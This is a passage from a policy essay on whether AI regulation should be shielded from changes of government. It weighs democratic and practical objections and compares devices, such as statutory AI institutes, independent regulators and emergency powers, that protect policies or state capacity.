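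Jamison attributes American stability to Congress, the agencies and the courts together, since none of them can easily rewrite the rules alone. He does not conclude that regulators need protection from dismissal. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telecommunications regulation in five countries in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that private investment depended on restraints against arbitrary decisions by officials, and that the institutions supplying those restraints differed from country to country.

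The argument fits power companies better than AI developers. Electricity regulation rests on long-established statutes and state commissions, which the Supreme Court's ruling did not change. The United States has no general AI statute, so Congress has given agencies little to apply and courts little to enforce. Dobkin and colleagues count 2,441 regulations in 2025 against 68 acts of Congress. A change of president affects more rules when the executive makes most of them.

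### The case against

Insulating AI policy from elections can block a change that voters chose. Trump promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's AI order, won, and cancelled it. If Biden had given the same duties to commissioners whom Trump could not remove, people who voted for the change would not have got it. Supporters of insulation can reply that few people vote on AI alone, and that AI was rarely the main issue even in the 2026 midterms. But the same is true of most policies, and governments do not normally treat that as a reason to shield them from elections.

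A related objection is that one parliament should not bind the next. In Britain and New Zealand it legally cannot, because a later parliament can repeal almost any act. The methods available there can only make it harder to change course. Defenders can reply that all legislation does this, and that a government that has to pass a repeal bill must at least explain itself in public. Ayres put the guardrails on hold without a vote in parliament.

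Insulation may also produce worse institutions. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups in power know their opponents will eventually control the agencies they create. They therefore protect those agencies with detailed procedures and restrictions, and opponents add further restrictions in return for their votes. The resulting agency may be hard to capture but bad at its job. An AI regulator required by its founding act to use specific tests would be an example.

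The objection about mistakes is especially serious for AI. Bello y Villarino and Fraser cite a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. Regulation is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee what it should do, but changing it has become expensive and slow by the time the need is clear. The EU's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, and Canada introduced AIDA five months before the release of ChatGPT. Governments that had locked in either text would have needed to reopen it almost at once.

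Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because a late rule may be too expensive to impose. Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that predictable regulation matters for innovation, and they doubt that Australia's mixture of stalled and half-finished reforms provides it. Legislators can try to avoid both dangers by fixing the main duties in law and leaving the details to regulations. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets the next government empty the law of content.

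Waiting can bring better information. Australia's 2026 proposals for frontier AI, which are narrower than its 2024 guardrails, responded to a real breach. But the government learned of the breach only about three months after it happened, so a government that wants to wait for evidence also needs a way to collect it.

### Protecting the capacity to act

This last point suggests that the government's capacity to act should be treated differently from its particular policies, such as a cap on chip exports or a list of high-risk uses. Capacity includes expert staff, access to models, incident reports, emergency legal powers and a known procedure for using them. A party that wants strict rules needs this capacity as much as a party that wants few, because both have to know what AI systems can do.

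| Device | What it mainly protects | How a new government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviving bills | Work already done on a policy | Decline to revive the bill |
| Fixed start date | A particular policy | Pass an amending law, or stop enforcement if the date is only in a regulation |
| AI institute in statute | Capacity | Cut its budget or change its leaders |
| Independent regulator | Either, depending on its powers | Replace the commissioners in the United States; elsewhere, usually amend the law |
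| Outside auditors | Capacity to measure risks | Change who licenses them |
| Early federal rule | A particular policy | Repeal the rule or decline to enforce it |
| Talks with the opposition | Knowledge of current work | Ignore the briefing |
| Emergency plan | Capacity | Withdraw from the agreement |
| International agreement | Either, depending on its terms | Withdraw, or fail to carry it out |

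Recent changes of office partly follow this division. Trump's officials kept the American testing centre and most of the guidance on agencies' own use of AI, but dropped the chip caps. Burnham kept the AI Security Institute and its agreements with companies. Both leaders found what they kept useful, so the institutions might have survived without any legal protection. A statute would matter most under a president or prime minister who saw no use for them.

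The line is not always clear. Biden's reporting duty would have given any government information about the largest models, but for the companies it covered it was a regulation like any other, and Trump had campaigned against the executive order that created it. Deciding what to test is also partly political. The American centre turned towards foreign models and national security after the handover, and a future administration might want it to test for discrimination or effects on jobs.

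Capacity also passes to later leaders, who may use it in ways its creators would oppose. Lutnick's order to Anthropic relied on export control powers that Congress had granted in a 2018 law, before anyone was selling systems like Fable 5. A legislature that gives ministers emergency powers over AI can limit this risk by requiring published reasons, an expiry date and quick court review. Those limits would also apply to every later government, including one elected because it promised to act faster.
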